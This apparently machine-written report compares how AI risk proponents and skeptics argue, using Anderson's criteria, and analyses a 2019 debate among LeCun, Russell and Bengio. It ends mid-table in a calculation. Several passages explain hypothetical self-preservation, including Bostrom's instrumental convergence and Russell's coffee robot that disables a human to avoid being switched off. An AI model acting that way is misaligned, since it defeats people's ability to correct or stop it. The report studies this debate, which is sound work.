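# The epistemic conduct of prominent AI risk proponents and skeptics compared

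## The dispute and the signs of responsible conduct

The dispute over AI risk is about whether advanced artificial intelligence could cause human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Researchers, company leaders, philosophers and commentators take part. Risk proponents argue publicly that the danger is serious. Risk skeptics argue that it is negligible, badly supported or much overstated. Some risk skeptics are also capability skeptics, who doubt that current methods will produce very capable AI, although a capability skeptic may still fear AI's harms. Accelerationists hold that faster AI development is good and that slowing it is the greater danger.

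In May 2023 hundreds of prominent figures signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI on the same footing as pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, as the mathematician Sergiu Klainerman notes in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026). P(doom), a person's stated probability that AI causes extinction or a comparable catastrophe, varies enormously. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) cites 99% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy and effectively zero for Yann LeCun, the former head of AI at Meta. Most AI researchers are closer to LeCun. The 1,321 researchers who answered a 2023 survey question about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment gave a median estimate of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk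 Before and After a Public Event* (2026).

Proponents usually worry that an AI system will acquire goals that conflict with those of its developers and will be able to resist correction. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three conditions for such a loss of control. The system must be able to undermine human control, it must tend to use that ability, and people must have deployed it where it has the opportunity. Skeptics deny that one or more of these conditions will be met. Some argue that AI will never have the necessary capabilities, and others argue that monitoring will catch dangerous behavior in time.

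Klainerman is a recent example of a skeptic, writing in October 2026 after AI had produced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics. He accepts that many of the new AI proofs are correct, but he doubts recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system designs a better one. Present systems improve parts of their own machinery under human direction, which he thinks is far from a self-sustaining process. He compares it with trying to make a living cell from ordinary chemicals, where after seventy years biologists can produce many of the components but still cannot make them keep one another going.

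Most people cannot tell whether that comparison is a good one, and even specialists give answers that are hard to reconcile. Of the 111 AI experts in Field's survey, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated, so some must have agreed with both.

An outsider therefore ends up judging the speakers, and the speakers encourage this. In Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026), LeCun tells the public not to listen to the heads of AI companies, because they have "a vested interest" in making their products look powerful. LeCun is himself executive chairman of AMI Labs, a company trying to overcome the limits he sees in today's models, so his reasoning also justifies some caution about him.

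### Orthogonality and instrumental convergence

Much of the case for concern rests on two claims about goals and intelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom states both briefly in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012).

The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom uses "intelligence" narrowly, to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end. Such skill can serve any purpose, so a highly intelligent machine could have the sole aim of counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

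Bostrom argues that a machine could be excellent at planning and still lack whatever faculty makes moral facts move a person to act. This is his answer to the objection that a clever enough machine would see that this aim is pointless. He admits some exceptions. A very simple system may have no room for complicated goals, for instance, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not how likely developers are to build a machine with harmful goals.

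Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different goals have reason to seek the same means. The sand-counting machine cannot count once someone has switched it off, so it has a reason to stay on even if it does not value its own survival. A machine that calculates digits of pi has the same reason, and so does the coffee-fetching robot in computer scientist Stuart Russell's well-known example. Each also has a reason to prevent changes to its final goal, because with a different goal it would stop working toward the present one. Bostrom allows exceptions here too, such as an agent that rewrites its own goals so that others can trust it to keep a bargain.

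Philosophers still argue about the second claim. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin points out that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to "promote" a goal, and examines whether existing accounts can support the argument.

In Field's survey, 63% of AI experts had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew it only by name. According to the paper's abstract, only 21% had heard of it at all, which does not match the paper's own table. The respondents least concerned about AI risk were also the least familiar with such ideas. Field interprets this as a gap in education, but it is equally possible that people who find the risk implausible do not bother to read about it. The most concerned respondents knew slightly less about practical machine learning. Only about a tenth of the people Field contacted replied, and most of the safety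 researchers among them came through a single fellowship program.

### Anderson's test for laypeople

Philosophers have written a good deal about how someone without technical training can choose between experts who disagree. The most useful account for this report is Elizabeth Anderson's *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony* (2011). Anderson argues that a reader with a high-school education and access to the Web, who cannot check the science, can still make three assessments of the person who reports it.

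Anderson's first criterion is expertise, meaning whether the speaker has access to the evidence and the skill to evaluate it. Anderson ranks speakers on eight levels, from laypeople, through scientists trained in other fields, up to the recognized leaders of the field in question. The second criterion is honesty. Speakers fail it if they say what they don't believe, or if they report only some of their beliefs, knowing that the selection will mislead. The third is epistemic responsibility, meaning whether the speaker responds to others' evidence and arguments. Anderson calls people dogmatic if they ignore counterarguments, and arrogant if they expect to be believed on their say-so while refusing to justify themselves.

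She lists warning signs that a layperson can look for. These count against a speaker's honesty:

- conflicts of interest, such as money from someone with a stake in the claim;
- earlier scientific dishonesty, such as plagiarism or faked data;
- misleading statements, such as selective use of data or quotations out of context;
- persistent misrepresentation of opponents, or false accusations of dishonesty against them.

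And these count against a speaker's epistemic responsibility:

- evasion of peer review, which covers refusing to share data or methods without good reason and going to the press before making the case to experts;
- dialogic irrationality, her term for repeating a claim after a public refutation without responding to the refutation;
- promoting crackpot theories in other fields;
- voluntary association with crackpots.

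Anderson illustrates dialogic irrationality with an imaginary exchange. Someone who denies evolution says that there are no transitional fossils between species. A paleontologist answers by naming a series of whale fossils that begins with a four-legged land animal. Along the series, the hind limbs gradually disappear and the nostrils move to the top of the head. The denier then repeats, more emphatically, that there are no transitional fossils. A listener who knows nothing about whales can tell that the denier hasn't answered the paleontologist.

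Anderson then supposes that the denier had instead said that two of the animals in the series, *Ambulocetus* and *Rodhocetus*, cannot be ancestors of whales because they were reptiles. This is false, but it has the form of a rational answer because it addresses the evidence and gives a reason for rejecting it. By Anderson's test, the denier has now done nothing irrational. A layperson can use the test to tell whether someone is taking part in an argument, but not whether the argument is any good.

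She does not require scientists to answer everybody. The criterion applies only where a reader can verify that a dialogue has taken place. This limit matters for well-known people in the AI dispute, who have far more critics than they could answer.

### Five markers and four grades

Anderson's first assessment does little to distinguish the two sides on AI. LeCun and Yoshua Bengio have both won the Turing Award, the highest honor in computer science, and Bengio in 2023 put the probability of a catastrophic outcome at 20%. Her other two assessments are more helpful. Combined with one criterion from an earlier philosopher, they give five markers, or signs of responsible conduct that a reader can check without technical knowledge.

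- Answers critics. The person responds to the substance of a public objection before making the same claim again. This is the reverse of dialogic irrationality.
- Admits errors. When someone has shown that a particular statement was wrong, the person says so publicly and stops relying on it.
- Makes scoreable predictions. The person says what will happen and by when, clearly enough for a stranger to mark the forecast right or wrong later.
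- Opens work to scrutiny. The person publishes arguments, methods and data where qualified people can attack them. The source is Anderson's item on peer review.
- Describes opponents fairly. The person gives the other side's view in terms that side would recognize, and does not accuse it of dishonesty without evidence.

The marker for errors, whether people revise their claims when mistakes are found, comes from Anderson's case study of climate science. In 1998 three researchers published a reconstruction of past temperatures that showed a steep recent rise. Two critics attacked it in 2003. The US National Academy of Sciences investigated and found some errors but confirmed the substance of the result. One of the original researchers corrected the errors and published new work with better data. Some opponents kept alleging fraud in the 1998 paper, ignoring both the investigation and the corrections.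 Anderson argues that a layperson can see who revised their claims and who did not.

Anderson's lists don't include predictions. That criterion comes from Alvin Goldman's *Experts* (2001), the paper that began much of this literature. Goldman proposed five things for a novice to look at: which expert does better in the argument, whether other experts agree, how third parties rate the experts, what interests and biases they have, and their track records. A track record is only useful if the expert has made claims definite enough to be wrong.

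Some of Anderson's warning signs make poor markers. A conflict of interest is a circumstance, not an act, so it can be a reason to examine a person's conduct more closely, but it can't be assessed as conduct. The two signs about crackpots are of little use here because Anderson restricts them to theories that the public already knows to be baseless, and applying them to the AI dispute would mean assuming that one side is wrong.

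Each marker can receive one of four grades:

- Met: the person did what the marker asks. An invented example is a researcher who predicts that no AI system will pass a certain exam by 2025, sees one pass, and writes a post to say that the prediction was wrong and why.
- Partly met: the person did some of it and left out something important. An essayist thanks a critic for correcting a date and ignores the critic's main objection.
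- Not met: the person had a clear occasion and did not take it. A professor hears a rebuttal in a live debate, says nothing about it, and makes the same claim in a lecture the following week.
- No record: nothing public shows the person facing the occasion at all. Nobody has ever shown an engineer's published claims to be wrong, so the engineer has had no error to admit.

The last two grades are easy to confuse, especially with predictions. Someone who constantly talks about the future in terms that no event could contradict has not met the marker, while someone who makes no forecasts has no record. The grades apply to acts, so the same person can do well on one marker and badly on another, or behave better in one year than in the next.

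### What the markers cannot establish

Anderson designed her test so that laypeople could find out whether trustworthy experts agree, and then accept what those experts agree on. It cannot serve that purpose in the dispute over AI risk. Climate scientists do agree, and she cites a survey in which 97% of actively publishing climatologists said that human activity contributes significantly to warming. Where experts have not reached a consensus, she advises laypeople to suspend judgment.

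Some risk proponents would say a consensus exists. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) asserts a "broad consensus" that catastrophic outcomes from misaligned AI are a significant threat. Its evidence includes the 2023 statement, warnings from company leaders, and a survey in which 38% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome. This falls well short of Anderson's standard. The statement calls the risk a priority but gives no probability, and most of the survey's respondents gave a chance below 10%. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the nearest thing to the expert reports she recommends, describes opinion on loss of control as varying greatly. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also found scattered views among 272 experts. When asked which three kinds of AI risk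 worried them most, no more than 27% chose any one risk, although the question covered harm up to 2030 and not extinction in particular.

The two sides may nearly agree that the risk deserves research. Anderson advises suspending judgment on how large it is. A reader who does so can still use the signs of responsible conduct for smaller decisions, such as whose account of the other side to rely on and whose claims to double-check.

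A separate objection is that laypeople cannot apply such tests as easily as Anderson thinks. *Second-order assessment of scientific expert claims and sharing epistemic burdens*, a paper in the philosophy journal *Episteme*, questions whether a high-school education prepares anyone to detect plagiarism or to judge whether a literature shows a consensus. It gives the example of a planned Ebola vaccine trial in Ghana, which the country's Food and Drugs Authority had approved but its Academy of Arts and Sciences called unsafe. Both bodies had qualified people, and most of the public heard about the dispute through newspapers and radio, where Anderson's criteria were hard to apply. The paper proposes that experts take on more of the work by telling the public about their qualifications, track records and the state of opinion in the field.

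In *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* (2024), Neil Levy accepts that criteria like Goldman's and Anderson's are the right ones and that people use them. But he argues that people can only use them to extend trust from sources they already rely on to new ones, so a person who starts out trusting the wrong sources will go on doing so. He is especially doubtful about judging expertise by who argues better, because a smooth rebuttal shows familiarity and debating skill, and a well-prepared debater will probably outshine a real expert who debates badly.

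The five markers avoid part of this difficulty because they are based on whether a reply exists, not on who won the argument. But a reader still needs some grasp of the subject to judge whether an essayist ignored the "main" objection, or whether someone has shown a claim to be wrong. Grades that depend on such judgments are less reliable than grades that depend on a date or a published retraction.

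Even if every grade were correct, conduct would be only indirect evidence of who is right. People who answer objections and correct mistakes have more chances to discover their errors, so the claims they still hold should on average be somewhat better. The strength of this evidence depends on how differently speakers behave when they are right and when they are wrong. Suppose speakers who are right about a question answer their critics 60% of the time, and speakers who are wrong do so 50% of the time. A reader who starts at even odds and sees one speaker answer a critic should then put the chance that the speaker is right at 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.5), or about 55%. If the wrong speakers answered only 30% of the time, the figure would be about 67%. These rates are invented, and nobody can measure the real ones for AI catastrophe without already knowing which side is right.

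A reader also cannot add up the grades of several people on one side. Allies read each other, face the same critics and often pick up the same ways of replying, so good conduct by five of them is much weaker evidence than good conduct by five independent people.

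## Choosing who stands for each side

Any comparison of the two sides also depends on whose conduct a reader examines. Both sides have careful and careless speakers, and no reader has time to study them all, so the choice of sample can determine the result in advance.

### A worked example

Suppose each side has six well-known speakers, and each speaker's score is the number of the five markers they meet. The scores below are invented. For simplicity, the blunt speakers are also the ones who score badly, which need not be true of real people.

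| Side | Three careful speakers | Three blunt speakers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proponents | 5, 4, 4 | 2, 1, 1 | 17 |
| Skeptics | 4, 4, 4 | 2, 2, 1 | 17 |

An essayist who favors the proponents compares the three careful proponents with the three blunt skeptics. The proponents average 4.3 markers and the skeptics 1.7, so the essayist concludes that proponents behave far better. Another essayist, who favors the skeptics, compares the three careful skeptics with the three blunt proponents and finds that the skeptics average 4 and the proponents 1.3. Both essayists correctly report scores from the same set of twelve speakers, but across the whole set each side averages 2.8.

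Even an unbiased choice of people can make two equal sides look different. There are 400 ways to choose three people from each side. The proponents come out ahead in 164 of them, the skeptics in 164, and the two sides tie in 72. A reader who chose at random would therefore have an 82% chance of finding a difference.

### Four distortions

A larger sample reduces random error but doesn't correct selection bias, which can arise in at least four ways.

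Most readers begin with people they have heard of, but startling claims attract attention, so a sample of famous people will probably contain too many of the boldest speakers from both sides, and not necessarily in equal numbers. In 2026 Jacob Coxon, a former employee of OpenAI and Anthropic, appeared with the television journalist Anderson Cooper and said that the human species might not be here in five years. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) rejects that forecast in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*. He calls Coxon "the media darling of the moment" and complains that the media rarely separate what Coxon is in a position to know from speculation. Bold claims also bring attention to critics of the industry. According to the newsletter Understanding AI, the writer Ed Zitron has built a following by arguing that OpenAI will never turn a profit, and expects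 the company to collapse within a few years.

People who talk more also make more mistakes. Suppose a commentator makes 100 checkable claims and gets 10 wrong, while a professor makes 10 and gets 2 wrong. A critic who counts errors will find five times as many for the commentator, whose error rate is half the professor's. In December 2024, in *Casey (Newton) Strikes Out*, Marcus listed warnings he had issued since 1998, on subjects from driverless cars to the economics of AI companies. He also admitted one mistake, about how soon machines would pass a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. Someone who had published only two forecasts in those years could not have produced such a list, of successes or of failures. Where a person's claims can be counted, the error rate is a fairer measure than the number of errors.

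The kind of work people do also affects how they argue. A campaigner repeats a short message to as many people as possible, while a scholar has to satisfy referees and usually has time to add qualifications. If a reader compared Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, with Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who doubts that AI is close to human intelligence, any difference might come only from the contrast between campaigning and scholarship. The same would be true of a comparison between Stuart Russell, a professor on the proponents' side, and the founder of an accelerationist movement.

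The last distortion is choosing the worst opponents to represent the other side. People tend to know their own side well, including its more careful members, but to know the other side mainly from statements that annoyed them. A December 2024 dispute among writers on AI shows how this happens.

### Newton's two camps

Technology journalist Casey Newton wrote *The phony comforts of AI skepticism* for Platformer just after attending the Curve, a Berkeley conference about the future of AI. In it, he divided critics of AI into two main camps. External critics, who write on social networks and in newsletters, hold that AI "is fake and sucks". Internal critics, who build or research AI systems, hold that it is "real and dangerous". Newton put himself in the second camp.

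According to Newton, the first camp argues that large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, predict text without understanding it. Its members say that making the models bigger has begun to bring smaller improvements and that the limits are permanent. They conclude that the industry will probably never recover its investment and that superintelligence is unlikely to arrive soon, if ever. Newton wrote that he had come to associate this view with Marcus. He conceded that Marcus "doesn't say that AI is fake and sucks, exactly", but said that Marcus's arguments were useful to people who do.

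Marcus soon replied, in *Hard-forked! Casey Newton's distorted portrait of Gary Marcus and AI skepticism*, that this was not his view and that he had told Newton so by email before the essay appeared. He expects artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities, but not soon and not from LLMs alone. He thinks LLMs are overrated but already dangerous, because an AI that can't tell what is true can still produce propaganda, and an army could use an unreliable one to choose targets. Marcus said he would bet a lot on diminishing returns from LLMs, but "wouldn't bet the entire species on it". He thought even a 5% chance of being wrong was reason enough to start preparing, and he wanted a global treaty.

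Marcus is therefore a capability skeptic who fears AI's harms, a combination Newton's scheme does not cover. The technology writer Edward Ongweso (2024) made a broader complaint in *The phony comforts of the AI industry's useful idiots*. He called the division "at best useless" because it leaves out the companies' finances, the politics of the technology and much of the harm AI already does. He added that Newton had named only one critic in the first camp and misrepresented him.

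Newton did not withdraw the division. Marcus quotes the journalism professor David Karpf, who read Newton's follow-up and reported that Newton still considered the framing fair. Disconnect's *Dismissing critics has "real and dangerous" consequences* reports that Newton also denied ignoring present harms and pointed to his own reporting on deepfakes. His original essay deserves "partly met" on the marker for describing opponents fairly. Newton asked Marcus for comment and printed several of his answers, including Marcus's belief that powerful AI will arrive by other methods. But he also attributed to Marcus a position that Marcus had disowned in writing.

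Marcus then made much the same mistake. He had objected that Newton equated a whole field with one person, and had named fifteen other LLM critics Newton could have mentioned. But in his second reply he wrote that optimists "never say they're sorry when their predictions are wrong", and his examples were a few companies and executives, a poor basis for a claim about optimists in general. He also told readers not to take his word for it, but nearly all the reactions he quoted came from people who disliked Newton's essay.

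### How many camps there are

Benjamin Riley, who writes about AI in education, tried to do better. Riley (2024), in *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?*, sorted the people he knew of into nine groups:

- cognitive scientists who think LLMs fall short of human reasoning, such as Mitchell;
- neuroscientists and linguists who study what LLMs can and cannot do with language;
- critics of AI art and literature, such as the author Ted Chiang;
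- skeptics of AI in schools;
- scholars who see AI as a tool of oppression, such as Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender;
- "neo-Luddite" commentators, such as Zitron;
- skeptics of AI doom, such as Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor at Princeton;
- technical writers who explain how the systems work and where they fail;
- Marcus, who gets a category to himself because he fits several of the others.

Riley asked whether the members of each of the first eight believe that AI is fake or that it sucks, and answered "no" for seven and "kind of" for the neo-Luddites. When he pressed Newton to name skeptics other than Marcus, Newton offered only Zitron and *Pivot to AI*, a publication by Amy Castor and David Gerard. Riley puts all three writers among the neo-Luddites. If Riley's account is right, Newton treated the group that best fitted his description as the whole movement.

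Riley belongs to the movement and counts Marcus as a friend, so he is not a neutral observer, and he warns that the list is incomplete and reflects his own perception. However, the programmer Simon Willison (2024), who is on the list, said in a note on *Who and What comprise AI Skepticism?* that his place among the technical skeptics sounded right. The critics of Newton's essay also disagree with one another, as one would expect if Riley is correct. The *Disconnect* article defends Marcus against Newton but rejects Marcus's belief that superintelligence will eventually arrive, calling general AI a science-fiction dream.

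Among Riley's groups, only the skeptics of AI doom focus mainly on the extinction argument. A study comparing "AI skeptics" with risk proponents would mix people who dispute that argument with people who object to AI-written novels. Riley also mentions Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio together as scientists close to the cognitive scientists' view of LLMs, although they are on opposite sides of the extinction debate.

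One difficulty is that whether current methods will soon produce very capable AI is a separate question from whether AI could cause a catastrophe. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid progress toward superhuman AI, answers yes to both, while LeCun answers no to both. The founders of Mechanize, a company that aims to automate most work, expect very capable AI but are not much worried about extinction. Marcus doubts current methods and worries about harm, although by September 2026 he was calling the constant focus on the end of the world an absurd fantasy that had made matters worse. These positions don't fit on a single scale. Timothy B. Lee, who writes *Understanding AI*, describes a spectrum from people who expect superintelligence to kill everyone to people who think AI is practically useless. He mentions Marcus at the "useless" end, which again leaves no room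 for the view that AI is both unreliable and dangerous.

### The November 2026 statement on Anthropic

Joint statements are no better for sorting people. The Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that organized the 2023 statement on extinction, published *The MisAnthropic Statement* on November 18, 2026, the day before shares in Anthropic began trading. It says that Anthropic warns about AI that improves itself "yet races to build it first", has weakened its safety pledges, and "is not a safe AI company". *'Not a safe AI company': MisAnthropic Statement targets Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the Center's complaints included the company's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people had signed by November 24.

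The signatories include the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who won the Turing Award; the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker, a risk skeptic; and the physicist Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns against extreme risks from AI. Marcus also signed, as did Nate Soares, who believes that superintelligent AI would kill everyone, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded the accelerationist movement e/acc under the name "Beff Jezos".

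They had different reasons. Tegmark accuses Anthropic of endangering everyone to enrich itself in the Future of Life Institute's *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026). Verdon worries that Anthropic will use regulation to impose safety requirements on its competitors, according to Dellinger's *The Accelerationists Are Trying to Stop Anthropic* (2026). Marcus said his concerns were not limited to Anthropic. Five days after signing, Pinker published *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), an essay partly about "the difference between AI safety and AI doom".

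Dellinger thinks the text was vague enough for almost anyone to sign. That is a little unfair, since the open-model advocate Nathan Lambert agreed that Anthropic seeks power but still found the wording too strong. But the statement gives neither a probability of extinction nor a timeline for dangerous AI. Pinker, Soares and Verdon all signed it, so using the signatures to define a side would put all three on the same one.

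### The comparison group

A fairer method is to fix a list of people before grading anyone and to match them by role. The comparison group covers four roles, with people from both sides in each.

| Role | Name | Side | Who they are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pioneers of deep learning | Geoffrey Hinton | Proponent | Turing Award winner who left Google in 2023 and has warned about AI since |
| | Yoshua Bengio | Proponent | Turing Award winner and professor in Montreal; chairs the *International AI Safety Report* |
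| | Yann LeCun | Skeptic | Turing Award winner, formerly at Meta, now executive chairman of AMI Labs |
| Academic computer scientists | Stuart Russell | Proponent | Professor at Berkeley and co-author of a standard AI textbook |
| | Melanie Mitchell | Skeptic | Professor at the Santa Fe Institute |
| | Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor | Skeptics | Princeton researchers who wrote *AI Snake Oil* |
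| Public advocates | Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares | Proponents | Co-founder and president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants a halt to work on superintelligence |
| | Gary Marcus | Skeptic | Emeritus professor at New York University who sold a machine-learning company to Uber |
| | Steven Pinker | Skeptic | Harvard psychologist and author of popular books |
| | Marc Andreessen | Accelerationist | Venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI |
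| | Guillaume Verdon | Accelerationist | Founder of e/acc and of the hardware company Extropic |
| Researchers who write mainly online | Daniel Kokotajlo and the AI Futures Project | Proponents | Former OpenAI researcher and the forecasting group he leads |
| | Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil | Skeptics | Founders of Mechanize |
| | Quintin Pope and Nora Belrose | Skeptics | Machine-learning researchers who argue that AI will be easy to control |

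Matching people by role reduces two of the distortions, because people in the same role are more alike in fame and kind of work. The best match is among the pioneers. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun shared a Turing Award for the same body of work, but only Hinton and Bengio signed the 2023 statement on extinction, as IT Brew's *AI CEOs sign statement warning they're ushering in risk of extinction* (2023) notes. Expertise or standing can't easily explain a difference in their conduct. The list also covers several kinds of skeptic, and it keeps the accelerationists separate so that nobody judges Mitchell by Verdon's posts.

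The public advocates are the least well matched. Yudkowsky and Soares work on AI risk more or less full time, Pinker writes about it occasionally, and Andreessen has money in the industry. Some labels are also debatable. The Mechanize founders want faster automation and could reasonably count as accelerationists, while Marcus agrees with the proponents about regulation.

The groups also differ in size, with six named proponents, eleven skeptics and two accelerationists, so a reader who counts embarrassing episodes will probably find more among the critics of AI risk. Comparing people within the same role and using rates instead of totals partly correct this.

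A more serious weakness is that the group includes no heads of the largest AI companies. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic all signed the 2023 statement, so they could count as proponents. This report leaves them out because their personal conduct is difficult to separate from their companies' marketing and legal interests. The omission probably makes the proponents look better, since the November 2026 signatories accuse Amodei's company of racing to build what it warns about. Leaving out Zitron may also make the skeptics look better, although his main subject is the industry's finances rather than extinction.

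The selection wasn't blind either, because anyone who knows the dispute well enough to draw up such a list already has an opinion of the people on it. Choosing names at random from everyone who has written about AI risk would avoid that problem, but most of those chosen would have faced few public challenges, so their grades would mostly be "no record".

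## How skeptics answer the arguments about machine goals

LeCun, Russell and Bengio, all in the comparison group, argued about machine goals in a public Facebook thread in September 2019. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* preserves the text, so readers can check who replied to what.

The thread began with an article that LeCun and the neuroscientist Tony Zador had just published in *Scientific American*. They argued that people overestimate the threat of an accidental AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate. They wrote that intelligence doesn't produce that drive any more than horns do.

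A commenter, Elliot Olds, objected that the people who worry about AI don't rely on this confusion. They think power and survival are useful for almost any goal. For example, an AI trying to make as much money as possible on the stock market would resist being shut down because it would stop earning. Olds had never seen LeCun address this point.

A reply to an objection like this can answer it, repeat an earlier claim, or change the point.

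### Russell's coffee robot and LeCun's five replies

Russell supported Olds with a toy example that directly answers the article. It is a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent chooses actions to collect as much reward as it can. The robot in the example gets reward only for fetching coffee. A human might switch it off, and it has a button that disables the human. The robot's best plan includes pressing the button, however small the chance of being switched off, even though nobody gave it hatred or a survival instinct. Russell added that this point "cannot be addressed" because it is simple mathematics.

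When Bengio asked for a response, LeCun accurately restated the argument that a robot will develop self-preservation as a subgoal because it can't fetch coffee if it's dead. He then gave five replies.

1. Once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no further reason to survive and people can turn it off. This answers Russell only in part, since the danger in his example comes before the delivery.
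2. Designers would have to be unbelievably stupid to give a superintelligent machine an open-ended objective with no safeguards. This answers Russell. It denies that anyone would build the robot, not that the robot would behave as he says.
3. Competent designers would include a way to add new terms to the objective later, much as education and laws shape people. This also answers him, but with a gap. Bostrom had argued in 2012 that a machine has a reason to resist changes to its goals, and LeCun does not explain why this one would accept them.
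4. Even a superintelligent machine would be open to physical attack. A virus is far less intelligent than a person and can still kill one. This changes the point, from whether the machine would have a motive for harm to whether it would win.
5. A machine built only to stop a rogue AI would always beat it, given similar computing resources. This changes the point in the same way.

The last two are not evasive. The original article was about the threat of a takeover, so it matters whether a machine could succeed at one, and LeCun had addressed motive first.

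*Reply to LeCun on AI safety* (Muehlhauser 2016) quotes an earlier Facebook post in which LeCun compared a dangerous AI to a car with a huge engine and no brakes, and proposed using a specialized AI to defend against it. LeCun had labeled the post as not really serious. Muehlhauser, a former head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, assumed that the label covered only the proposal, so he did not answer it. In 2019 LeCun made the proposal again without the label. This was not dialogic irrationality, because Muehlhauser had given no refutation of the proposal for LeCun to ignore.

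Muehlhauser objected to another part of the post, in which LeCun had written about an AI designed to be malevolent. Muehlhauser knew of nobody who feared that, and the concern was about goals that harm people incidentally. LeCun's accurate summary three years later suggests he had understood the argument by then, although he still wrote of machines "turned evil".

### Zador's objection about the best solution

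Zador asked why disabling the human would be the robot's best option. He argued that a robot with limited power would risk retaliation, perhaps from robots that people had built for protection. An all-powerful robot could keep itself running in countless other ways, such as putting a force field around its off switch. Zador concluded that killing humans would almost never be the best option. He was questioning whether Russell's example resembles the real world.

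Russell repeated that disabling the human *is* optimal in the problem as he had defined it, and he compared Zador to someone who denies that 2 + 2 = 4 because one of the 2s might have been a 3. His claim about the problem is correct but doesn't show that the example is realistic. He did answer the suggestion about the force field, saying that a robot nobody can switch off is one of the outcomes he wants to prevent. Zador replied that Russell's example was like choosing 642 and −638 when asked for two numbers that add up to 4, which is a solution but not a natural or likely one. Russell did not address this analogy.

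LeCun repeated his claim that simple terms in the objective would prevent the behavior, along with the analogy of a car without brakes. He also made a new argument, that subgoals are much weaker drives than built-in ones. Otherwise, he said, non-social animals such as orangutans would try to dominate too. Nobody in the thread answered him.

### Bengio's summary and Facebook's objectives

Francesca Rossi, another AI researcher, asked why anyone would build machines not aligned with human values. Russell replied that people do it all the time, because the standard method in AI is to choose a fixed objective and assume it's the right one. His examples included social media systems that maximize clicks.

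Bengio then summarized the debate, writing that LeCun and Zador thought people would be stupid not to program in protections, while Russell feared that the protections would always leave a gap for a powerful AI to exploit. Perhaps a 99.9% chance of solving the problem satisfied the two skeptics but not Russell, given what was at stake.

Zador agreed with much of what Bengio wrote, including that alignment is important and unsolved. LeCun corrected two points, saying that setting objectives for superhuman entities is not a new problem, because laws already do it for corporations, and that his defensive AIs would be more like police than soldiers. Bengio therefore gets a rating of "met" for describing opponents fairly. The evidence is unusually good because the opponents read his description and mostly accepted it. He was also fair about Russell's omissions, noting that Russell had not explicitly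 answered the idea of defensive robots beyond a remark that the National Rifle Association would approve.

LeCun, who worked for Facebook at the time, offered the company as an example of how people correct objectives. He said it had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier and had stopped using time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. Russell countered that Facebook's platform was not very smart but was extremely powerful because it reached billions of people, and that the company had still given it the wrong objective. He acknowledged that Facebook had managed to reset the objective.

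LeCun called the story unremarkable, saying that bad side effects appear and people take measures against them. This answers Russell, but it also changes LeCun's position. In his second reply, he had said that only very stupid people would build in a bad objective. On his new account, ordinary companies did so and repaired the damage afterward.

He thought he and Russell might agree that nobody can predict every consequence of a fixed set of incentives, so objectives must be open to revision, and people must revise them when harm appears. He described their remaining disagreement more clearly than anyone else in the thread, suggesting that it was over the risk of accidentally producing a system with a bad objective that nobody can change and enough power to threaten humanity.

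LeCun had claimed that something can be an existential threat only if it is designed to be one. Russell replied that nobody designed climate change. He said people created corporations to maximize profit, and fossil-fuel companies became powerful enough to obstruct any correction. LeCun did not mention climate change again.

LeCun had also said that without a visible path to autonomous machines, the debate was like arguing about the sex of angels. Russell thought this a very weak argument, because his concern applies to any system that optimizes a fixed objective, whatever its design. LeCun replied that essentially no existing AI was autonomous. He said that developers trained a system in advance, and it then carried out its task without regard to the objective.

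LeCun and Russell both receive a rating of "met" for answering critics on the coffee argument. Each still left at least one good objection unanswered, LeCun on climate change and Russell on Zador's second analogy.

### The coffee case in numbers

A small calculation shows how much of this disagreement is real. Suppose delivering the coffee is worth 1 to the robot, and *p* is the chance that someone switches the robot off before it delivers. The robot's expected value is 1 − *p* if it leaves the human alone, and 1 if it disables the human, because delivery is then certain. Disabling the human is therefore better whenever *p* is above zero, as Russell said. If *p* is 0.01, the choice is between 0.99 and 1.

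LeCun's safeguard is a penalty, *c*, for disabling a human. With the penalty, disabling the human yields 1 − *c*, so the robot is stopped only if *c* is larger than *p*.

| Chance of switch-off (*p*) | Penalty (*c*) | Leave the human alone | Disable the human | Better for the robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 0.99 | 1.00 | Disable |
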